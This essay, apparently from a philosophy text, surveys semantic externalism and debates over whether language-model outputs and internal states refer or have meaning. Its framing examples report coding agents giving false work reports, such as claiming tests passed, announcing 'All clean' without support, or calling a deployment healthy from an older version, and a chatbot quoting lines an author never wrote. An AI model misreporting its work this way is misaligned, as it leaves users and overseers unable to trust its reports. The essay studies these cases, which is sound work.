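# Semantic externalism and whether language model representations are about the world

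## Meaning, reference and the parts of a language model

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the word's history, the speaker's surroundings and the community whose language it is. Philosophers developed this view in the 1970s with human speakers in mind. They were arguing against an older assumption that a speaker's own ideas settle what her words mean, and positions that keep some form of that assumption are called internalist. The dispute matters for language models because people who build and inspect them say that a model represents a fact, believes a falsehood or lied about its work. People who say such things are assuming, usually without noticing, some view of what makes a word or an internal state about one thing rather than another.

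Software auditors now have to judge what a language model knew. For example, a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, finishes a job and writes "the tests passed". The log of its commands shows that they failed. The auditor reads both and writes that the model knew the tests had failed.

Comparing the words with the log is the easier half of her work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 work reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and announced "All clean". The line showed that a check had run, but not that the files were clean, and a later check found a formatting error. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model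 Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes a similar count of runs in which an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any. Both comparisons can be made without deciding what the agent knew.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an audit of 8,600 real sessions, uses a written rubric under which a claim counts as overselling if it would leave a reasonable user with a wrong picture, whatever the agent intended. A "severe" verdict, which 1.8% of the sessions in the public part of the data received, can rest on grave consequences alone or on the agent's state of mind. Reasoning text in which the agent records that its claim is false counts against it, while an agent that seems to "genuinely believe" a mistaken claim is excused. If an agent had no basis at all for what it wrote, the rubric faults the act regardless of belief. This is a sensible way to handle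 such cases, but it leaves open what the agent believed.

The auditor's sentence makes three assumptions. The first is that the agent's words are about this set of tests, run on this version of the code. Otherwise they are not false. (Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version, so its words were true of the older version and false of the new one.) The second is that something inside the model is about the failure itself, and not just about the string "FAILED" in a block of text. The third is that this something belongs to whoever or whatever made the statement, as a liar's knowledge belongs to the liar.

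### Reference, content and error

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it picks out. The extension of a general word such as "rabbit" is the set of things the word is true of. There is more to meaning than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Content is a broader notion. It is what a word, sentence or internal state expresses or is about, and it is what makes it possible for the word, sentence or state to be correct or mistaken.

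In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the problem of misrepresentation with a frog whose neural state fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. To say that the frog was wrong when it snapped at a bee, one needs a reason to hold that the state is about flies alone. Similarly, a coding agent might have an internal state that becomes active when tests fail and also when a harmless log line contains the word "error". Calling the second activation a mistake assumes that the state is about failure, which correlation alone cannot establish.

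### Names, water and arthritis

The older assumption was clearest in the description theory of names, which holds that a speaker associates a name with certain properties and that the name refers to whoever uniquely has most of them. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from 1970, Kripke (1980) raised two objections. First, speakers often know too little. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" has no description that singles anyone out, yet still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Second, speakers can be wrong. Suppose that all someone has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but that a man called Schmidt really did the work and Gödel later got hold of the manuscript. The description fits Schmidt, but Kripke holds that the speaker is still talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him. Peano is a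 real example. Many people know of him only as the discoverer of certain axioms that, as Kripke had heard, Dedekind found first, but those people have not been talking about Dedekind all along.

Kripke replaces the description with a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, the name spreads from speaker to speaker, and someone at the far end refers to that person because the chain leads back to him. An initial "baptism" fixes the reference, by pointing or by a description. After that, each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for whatever the previous person used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, even though their use of the name is still causally linked to the emperor.

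A description theorist can reply that the speaker does have a description in mind, "the man whom Jones calls Gödel". Kripke answers that speakers forget or misremember where they heard a name. If someone picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, he still refers to the orator. The actual chain determines the reference, whatever he believes about it. The cases show that a speaker can refer without identifying knowledge, and that mistaken beliefs do not change what the name refers to. They do not show which chains suffice. Children's use of "Santa Claus" may go back causally to a historical saint, but they probably do not refer to him. Kripke claimed only to have a better picture than the description theorists, and his picture includes the speaker's intention, which makes it awkward to apply to a machine.

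Hilary Putnam extended the argument to ordinary nouns. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he identified two assumptions: that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines extension. He argued that nothing could satisfy both. In the longer version, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain a liquid other than H2O, whose long formula he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the planet's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart, and Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth could be duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Oscar1's word "water" is still true of H2O and Oscar2's of XYZ, so their psychological state cannot by itself fix the extension.

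Putnam argues that the word already had that extension in 1750. When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", she means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as the stuff her community has been calling by that name, and it may take a great deal of science to find out which liquids qualify. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong without any way of knowing it. Some philosophers reject this step and hold that the word then covered any liquid with water's familiar properties, including XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points to a problem with the example itself. Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars could not be exact duplicates.

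Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids both difficulties. He could not tell the trees apart, and he said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" was true of elms and not of beeches. A duplicate of him on a planet where the two words were swapped would mean beeches by "elm". The difference comes from other people in the community. Some of them can recognise an elm, just as some can test whether a ring is gold, and the rest rely on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. The speaker's part is deference, which means using a word to mean whatever the community or its experts mean by it.

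Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended these results from words to thoughts in three steps. First, a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, most of them true, comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the belief. Second, Burge imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences and having heard the same words up to the visit, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Third, Burge argues that the man has no beliefs about arthritis in this imagined situation, because "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there and he has no other word that does. The belief he expresses by saying "I have arthritis in my thigh" may even be true. His inner history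 is the same in both situations but the contents of his beliefs differ, so those contents depend on his social surroundings.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the internalist Gabriel Segal answers that a patient who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh does not have the concept of arthritis. He has a different concept of his own, which he wrongly attaches to the English word. But at the doctor's, the patient accepts that he was wrong about arthritis and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh, which fits badly with Segal's answer. Segal has a better reply to Putnam, based on the concept of phlogiston. Phlogiston does not exist, so no sample of it gave the concept its content, yet the concept helps explain how people once reasoned and what they did. If reasoning works the same way whether or not a concept is about anything real, then perhaps the content that explains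 reasoning never depends on the surroundings. This puts pressure on the claim that all content is external, but it does not challenge Putnam's account of the extension of "water".

### Wide and narrow content

Two systems with the same internal states must share narrow content, which depends only on those states, but they can differ in wide content, which depends on their surroundings. Burge doubts that narrow content is very useful, Segal thinks ordinary content is already narrow, and many philosophers accept both kinds.

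Their reasons for keeping narrow content concern explanation and rationality. Oscar and his twin do the same things when thirsty, which suggests that they share the cause of their behaviour. Burge objects that sciences often classify causes by their normal environment. Even if a heart and an organ that pumps waste were similar enough for a surgeon to swap them, it would be reasonable to count them as different organs. The argument from rationality is harder to answer. In an example of Kripke's, Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres est jolie", moves to an unattractive part of London without realising that it is the same city, and concludes that London is not pretty. The wide contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, yet he has made no error of reasoning.

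Narrow content has proved difficult to define. It might be a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", but "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide content. It might be a role in inference, but this works much less well for "elm" than for "and", where it works well, and it does not obviously determine the conditions under which a belief is true. Or it might be a function from contexts to wide contents. The narrow content of Oscar's thought "water is wet" would then be a function that yields the content that H2O is wet for Earth and the content that XYZ is wet for Twin Earth. The context has to include the place where the thinker acquired the concept, since flying Oscar to Twin Earth would not immediately change what he thinks about. For a language model, that place would be its training, which could in principle differ between two models with identical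 weights.

An engineer may need only narrow content to predict the agent's next command, but the auditor needs wide content, because only wide content ties the report to one particular run of the tests.

### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can take in information from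 "class". After the last layer, the network computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones, P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A language model's internal states are the patterns of activation between its input and output. Researchers often treat these patterns as vectors and look for a direction that corresponds to a property. The textbook example comes from older, simpler word vectors, where subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

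Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network better predicts the next token in a large body of human writing. Critics who doubt that text alone could connect a system to the world have this stage in mind, as in the thought experiment of an octopus that learns to imitate messages by listening in on an undersea cable. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers, and reward it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code that works. Yang and colleagues note that such rewards may favour correct code and saying that the task is complete, while accurate reporting is harder to measure. Because each stage selects for something different, Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that the finished model only predicts tokens just because pretraining rewards prediction.

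An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools. When it runs a software test, the test program prints the result as text, which becomes part of the model's next input. The causal path from a failed test to the model's internal states is therefore short, whereas Feynman's name reaches the model only through what other people wrote.

### Words, states and speakers

Questions about meaning and reference apply to three things: the words the system produces, its internal states, and the model, or the character it presents, as a speaker. An answer for one does not settle the question for the others.

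The example of elms and beeches shows that a word can refer to one thing even when nothing inside the speaker distinguishes that thing from another. If a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, its "elm" could refer to elms even if none of its internal states distinguished them from beeches. Conversely, a model could have an internal state about the failed tests while writing "the tests passed", and the auditor's accusation depends on that being possible.

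A state can have content without being a belief. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's activations. The model then did worse at subject-verb agreement, which shows that it had been using that information, but few people would say that it had beliefs about nouns.

The speaker is the hardest of the three to pin down, because one network can write as a helpful assistant and then as a dishonest engineer in a story. If a user asks for that story, the model may write "the tests passed" while an internal state represents the tests in the story as having failed, and nobody has lied to the user. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes to have a speaker with beliefs. As Millière and Buckner report, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that the everyday practice of treating a system as answering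 questions already justifies ascribing to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find good evidence of internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the auditor could write "knew" without looking inside the model, whereas on Goldstein and Levinstein's, even finding an internal state about the failure might not justify the word.

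## Whether a model's words refer through their history

A reader who marks "Peano taught in Bologna" as an error in a machine-written biography assumes that the name refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If it refers to nobody, the sentence is not a false claim about him, so there is nothing to correct. Baggio and Murphy use this example in *On the referential capacity of language models* to show why the question of reference matters outside philosophy, although they doubt that a model's words refer. Such doubts are older than language models and start from the thought that a system that has only encountered symbols cannot connect them to things.

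### Symbols without a world

Harnad (1990) named this doubt in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or vectors to the things they are about. Harnad was attacking the theory that a mind is a symbol system, a set of tokens that explicit rules combine purely by shape and that someone can systematically interpret. The shapes are arbitrary, since nothing about the mark "horse" ties it to horses, and defining one symbol with others only produces more symbols. Harnad concludes that the symbols' meaning is "parasitic" on the people who interpret them, like the meaning of words in a book. Human thoughts need no outside interpreter, so thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

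Harnad imagines a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be her first language, Harnad thinks she cannot succeed, because every definition leads her only to more characters she does not know, and never to the things they refer to, such as horses.

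Defenders of the symbolic theory answered that the symbols get their meaning once the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that making this connection is nearly the whole problem. In his own proposal, the system stores copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina and uses them to learn a detector for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" attaches to this detector. New names can then be learned from descriptions that use grounded ones, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes."

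*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI. He denied that neural networks are symbol systems, because their patterns of connection do not combine according to a formal syntax, and he wanted to use them as feature detectors. His conclusion therefore does not apply directly to a language model. But the dictionary example still seems relevant to a network that learns only from text, because it builds its vectors entirely from relations between tokens.

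In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made the argument about networks of this kind. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Text used for pretraining contains only form. They argue that nobody can learn a relation by looking at one side of it, so a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

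Their thought experiment has two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, which has never been on land and knows no English, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting which reply will follow which message. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and wants to discuss how to build it, and later she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it has no idea what coconuts, ropes or bears are. They add a case from programming, in which a model reads any amount of Java code but never sees what the programs do when they run, and is then asked to execute one. They say this request is unfair because the training data leave out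 what the model would need.

This was a poor forecast of what models would be able to do. Models that learned mostly from text now give usable advice about building things and write large working programs. Bender and Koller did make one exception, for the unit tests in public Java code, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They accept that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. An agent that runs the tests and reads the results has considerably more grounding. The premise that the system has only form is therefore false when applied to a coding agent's work with its tests, though it may still be true of the agent's use of the name "Peano".

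The argument has another gap, which remains however well models perform. Bender and Koller ask what a system can learn from text, whereas the reader of the biography needs to know what a word in the output refers to. Putnam never learned to tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

### Luke, the ants and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) base their reply to the sceptics on this gap. They ask whether the words a model produces refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything when it produces them.

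They begin with a contrast adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, ants crossing the sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The trail has no meaning, although an onlooker can read something into it. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

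It is hard to explain Luke's reference to Peano by anything he knows. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", so his only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead. He could not tell the two men apart. Knowing that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" cannot explain the reference either, because the example works just as well if both men were called "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants in the history of his word, which goes back through the article and its sources to Peano.

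Suppose a developer trains a model on the same article and the model outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The sceptic says that the model had access only to form, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form does not determine reference, but they deny that the model had access only to form. Its input was words that people had used to refer to things, and those words have that history whether or not anything inside the model records it. Luke cannot learn the history from the article either, and he is wrong about whom it leads back to.

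This removes one argument against reference, but it does not establish that the model's words refer. For that, the right kind of chain must connect the model's use of "Peano" to Peano. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen describe this condition as membership of a linguistic community. Luke joined the community of people who use the name when he read the line about Peano, and the ants never did. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model joins such a community. They find it plausible because chat models take part in conversation in apparently ordinary ways, but they call this only prima facie evidence. The evidence must be weak given how they set up the problem, because the ants' trail also looks exactly like Luke's message. Answering questions and responding to corrections for an hour is stronger evidence than a single lucky pattern, but an imitation of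 a member would do those things too.

They do answer two reasons for excluding models. The first is that membership in a linguistic community may require drawing the inferences that other members draw, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They reply that these inferences are connections between words, which is what a language model is best at. The second is that perhaps only a speaker's intention can settle whether "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. They reply that the surrounding text often settles it, and that in the language model BERT the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. They also leave open the harder question of whether a model must intend to use a name as its community does.

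Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it competently. When Izzy writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would probably say that he has referred to Peano. If so, reference does not require sensory contact with the world beyond text. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out and sends messages asking for help, so reference may still require wanting or intending something.

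Baggio and Murphy do not think models are ordinary members of a community, because a model cannot locate itself in physical or social space and does not form intentions. They suggest that the character a model presents might be a better candidate for membership than the model. They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences. They think it would obviously be of no philosophical interest, even if it wrote as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the ant trails have no history of use, which on their view is exactly the difference between the two models.

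A better objection from Baggio and Murphy is that the theory doesn't fit all words. It fits names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", but it is much less clear what "democracy" would trace back to, and history can't determine what "here", "now" or "us" picks out on a given occasion. When the auditor reads "the tests passed", history at most gives "test" and "pass" their general meanings. Which run of which tests the agent's phrase refers to depends on the situation, including the user's request and the commands the agent has just run.

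### Whether training keeps the reference

Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, tries to settle part of what Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. In his example, which is much like Luke's case, Martha has heard only one thing about Barack Obama, a conspiracy theorist's false claim that he was not born in the United States. Yet when she asks who Obama is, her question is about him.

Koch divides the causal theory of names into an account of how someone first fixes a name's reference and an account of how later speakers take it over. A text-only model cannot point at a baby and name him, but it does not need to do so for a name already in use, because its developers trained it on texts by people who were using the name. Kripke also requires each new user to intend to keep the reference, and models cannot meet this condition if they have no mental states, as Koch assumes for the sake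 of argument. Koch replies that Kripke wanted this condition to exclude people like the man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his aardvark. People normally ensure continuity with earlier uses by intending it, but something else could ensure it too. Koch argues that a model's design does so, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. He notes that this is contingent, since engineers could build a system that departed from human usage.

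On Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch argues that models' words can refer on this version too, but Luke is a less convenient example for it. If the writer of his article had confused two logicians, the one piece of information that Luke has might come from Gödel.

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words refer but objects to the phrase "in just the same way". Training builds vectors from statistics about where words occur, and people do not appear to learn words like that. People also do things with words that a model cannot do. Someone whose words are in the training data may have been looking at a beach ball when she called it red. Other texts contain apologies and warnings, and Koch does not claim that models are sophisticated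 enough to apologize or warn.

Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he claimed that developers design models to continue the naming practices found in the training texts. He was not comparing mechanisms, and a model can continue those practices by very different means. Someone who cannot apologise or give warnings can still use a name. The causal theory also never required speakers to recognise the things they name.

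This is a good answer to Green, but there is another problem with the claim about design. Pretraining directly rewards the continuation of strings, and it preserves reference only as long as each string keeps the same referent. A user can change the referent by telling a chat model that Napoleon is his aardvark, and for the rest of the conversation the model will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Koch can accept this case, because he allows that a user may pass on a name within a single chat. But then what the word refers to depends on the user's stipulation and the model's response to it, as well as on the design.

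Green's alternative does not rely on histories. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb, but not that it means that the dog barks. His words would still have their Swahili meanings, whereas dust that settled in the same shape would not contain words at all. Because language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings, including words such as "not" and "every" that nobody introduced by a baptism. If the training texts use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, the name is ambiguous in the model's output. The context often resolves the ambiguity, but not always, as with people.

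Koch objects that Austin required the speaker to utter the words as belonging to a particular language, which seems to bring back the intention that Green wanted to avoid. He also argues that sensitivity to grammar is not enough to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and used it in a grammatical sentence, he would not be referring to a real person who, unknown to him, had that name.

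The second objection is convincing, and it matters in practice. Language models sometimes make up references to books and articles, and a made-up author's name may happen to belong to a real person. On Koch's account, the model has said nothing false about her if no chain leads from her to the output, whereas a false report about Peano, whose name was in the training data, is false about Peano. A fact-checker who sees only the sentences may not be able to tell which case is which.

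### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against the view that a word's history alone makes it refer to one thing rather than another. He calls this view naive externalism. He admits that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse it, but he thinks their optimism about models depends on it.

The argument uses a theory of explanation on which every "why" question contains a contrast, stated or not. In Peter Lipton's version, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has nothing corresponding to it in the history of not-Q. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get. John got paresis and José and Maryan did not because John had untreated syphilis and they did not. This is a good explanation even though only one in ten people with untreated syphilis gets paresis,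 because it has to identify a difference between John and the others, not the whole cause.

Ostertag then applies naive externalism to "water". The theory gives an acceptable account of why the word on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid that fills the lakes of Twin Earth, because H2O occurs in the word's history on Earth and XYZ does not. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of H2O that anyone ever called "water" contained oxygen, so both occur in the word's history. Adding that the use of the word traces back causally to H2O does not help, because it traces back to oxygen as well. Appealing to an original baptism does not help either, since oxygen was also present when somebody first said "this is water".

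An obvious repair is to appeal to speakers' deference to their community or its experts. The community as a whole cannot defer to itself, so Ostertag considers chemists. If chemists use "water" just when H2O is present, they also use it in the presence of oxygen. If they instead use it only for pure samples of H2O, and not only for pure samples of oxygen, their use does distinguish the two substances. But chemists don't use the word that way, since they ask for a glass of drinking water like anyone else. Ostertag therefore restricts the claim to their scientific communications. Ordinary speakers must then defer to chemists' scientific remarks but not their others, and it is hard to explain how they do this without mentioning anything they believe or can tell apart. Usage also varies within science. A chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes,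 but in a study sensitive to isotopes she means something more exact by "water". Ostertag concludes that no version of the repair works.

He may have given up on the chemists too early. The repairs fail because they require purity, but a looser repair seems to be available. People apply "water" to samples that are mostly H2O, including tap water, but not to oxygen on its own. All of the chemists' uses fit this pattern, which distinguishes H2O from oxygen. It does not settle how much salt or heavy hydrogen a sample of water can contain, but speakers may never have settled that either. The repair relies on some people's ability to sort samples and on what they would say about new ones. Naive externalism was meant to work without such abilities, but Putnam's account was not. On his account, the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the familiar samples, which excludes oxygen because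 it is not a liquid at room temperature.

The argument about oxygen applies to people as well as machines. Its speakers are human beings who drink water and wash in it, yet their history with water doesn't by itself explain why their word for it excludes oxygen. If the argument showed that models' words don't refer, it would show the same of people's words. It therefore counts against the simple theory in both cases. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the appeal to history risks making reference look too thin, as if it were only a link from an output back to an object.

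The consequences for models depend on who must supply the missing ingredient, and when. If it is needed only when people first give a word its reference, or only among the experts who maintain that reference, then a model could take over a word that already excludes oxygen. Luke took over a name that already excluded Gödel without ever having sorted logicians, and most speakers have never analysed a liquid. Koch's division of the theory helps because the argument about oxygen concerns how a word gets its reference, while a model needs only to inherit it.

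But having the right texts in the training data is not enough if every new user of a word has to contribute something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this point against Mandelkern and Linzen, noting that their view does not follow directly from externalism because Kripke required an intention to defer. Ostertag agrees about Kripke. He accepts that models could in principle refer if they can have such intentions or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

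## Whether a word needs a speaker who intends something

A person who picks up a name can meet Kripke's condition without noticing. On Koch's reading, when she adds the name to her vocabulary, she must intend it to keep its existing reference. After that, she keeps referring to the same person unless she forms a conflicting intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think that if speakers need an intention at all, it can only be a general one to take part in a linguistic community, and that many speakers could not put it into words. They know of no clear argument either way about whether a language model can have such an intention.

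### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue from two premises that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning. The first is that a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions. The second is that language models do not have those intentions. If both premises are true, a coding agent's report that "the tests passed" is neither true nor false, because it does not say anything.

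Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners had no reason to guess it.

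This is not enough to establish the premise. A speaker's intention may outweigh the obvious reading when the two conflict, but when there is no intention, the obvious reading might be enough to settle the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence, doesn't learn which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The first speaker's intention fixes the content of Sita's report, and she may not know what she has said. They think such cases are rare among people. A model that continues human usage might often be in a similar position, except that Sita presumably intends to defer to the person she overheard.

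They argue more generally that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and could belong to any number of possible languages. Conventions give them meanings, but something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about the back of a car in British English, so Sita's intention has to determine which variety she is speaking. But her intention isn't sufficient, because in Toronto she cannot use the sentence to talk about a car when she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand it that way.

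The surrounding text often determines which variety of English a model is writing, as with Mandelkern and Linzen's "kiwi". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the surrounding text is just more marks in need of an interpretation. But a chat model usually writes in reply to a person, whose question does have a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for this when they discuss "Malik is quite tall", where the speaker has to have some comparison in mind, such as other five-year-olds. They write that what a model says with "tall" is indeterminate, assuming that the model is not "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt, but in conversation a model nearly always does rely on the prompt this way.

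### What a model would need

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require speakers to have intentions but allow them to be implicit, because a child can speak meaningfully without having the concept of a convention. Sita has separate concepts for the two things called "bat", the animal and the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

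They argue that models lack even this. Tokens are frequent strings of letters and need not be units of meaning. The letters "bat" receive the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, and they see no way for the network to encode that its vectors stand for words. Since training rewards the prediction of tokens, any implicit intentions a model has would be intentions to complete a sequence. They also point out that a program picks each token partly at random, which can lead a model to give contradictory answers to the same question.

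Some of these arguments are weak. Randomness is a setting that engineers can turn off, and nobody would expect turning it off to give the outputs meaning. The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. As Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, attention then adjusts that vector to the context, so a later layer can distinguish the animal from the sports equipment, and that layer's state affects which word comes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention in Sita. They can still object that such a state represents a pattern in the use of the word "bat" rather than an animal, but facts about tokens do not establish that claim, because it is about the content of internal states.

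### Meaning by pretence

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. Someone who finds an ants' trail in the shape of an English sentence automatically reads it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call this "ersatz meaning" and think that a model's outputs have it too.

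Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading answers her question and it is more likely to teach her something. She can learn that bats fly even though nobody has told her so. A reader who took the sentence to be about cricket bats would have chosen a reading less likely to teach her something, but she would not have misunderstood the sentence.

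Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, object that if chatbot outputs mean nothing, it is hard to say what is wrong with a bad one. In 2025, Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT replied that it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. If the replies meant nothing, they did not misquote her, but were only strings she was likely to read as misquotations. Stone and Stojnić admit that critics could talk like this, but they find it cumbersome and worry that the same reasoning would make all meaning depend on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept a cumbersome description. But an auditor who accepted their view could not call the agent's report false, only likely to give readers a false belief.

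Stone and Stojnić make a better argument with an example about people. Dr. X means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse, who carries out a medical test at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to say that the message only seemed to have a meaning. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a sentence has a public meaning even when that meaning differs from what the speaker had in mind. Anyone who agrees with the nurse should be less sure that Sita's private intention settled the meaning of "bat". Still, Dr. X did intend to write an English sentence about a test. The example shows that words can mean something their author didn't intend, but it doesn't quite show that they can have meaning without an author who intends anything.

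### Replacing the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić reject the premise about intentions and accept that chatbots probably have none. Most other critics of the argument do the same, but they disagree about what replaces intentions.

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp uses David Kaplan's distinction between "subjectivist" semantics, on which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and "consumerist" semantics, on which they get it from the language in use. She argues that human speech has meaning in both ways and a model's output only in the consumerist way. This is a real difference between people and models, but it does not make the model's meaning an illusion. The title of her 2025 paper, *Reference without intentions in large language models*, expresses the same position. The "boot" example is a fair challenge to it, since a consumerist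 still has to explain what makes an output British English.

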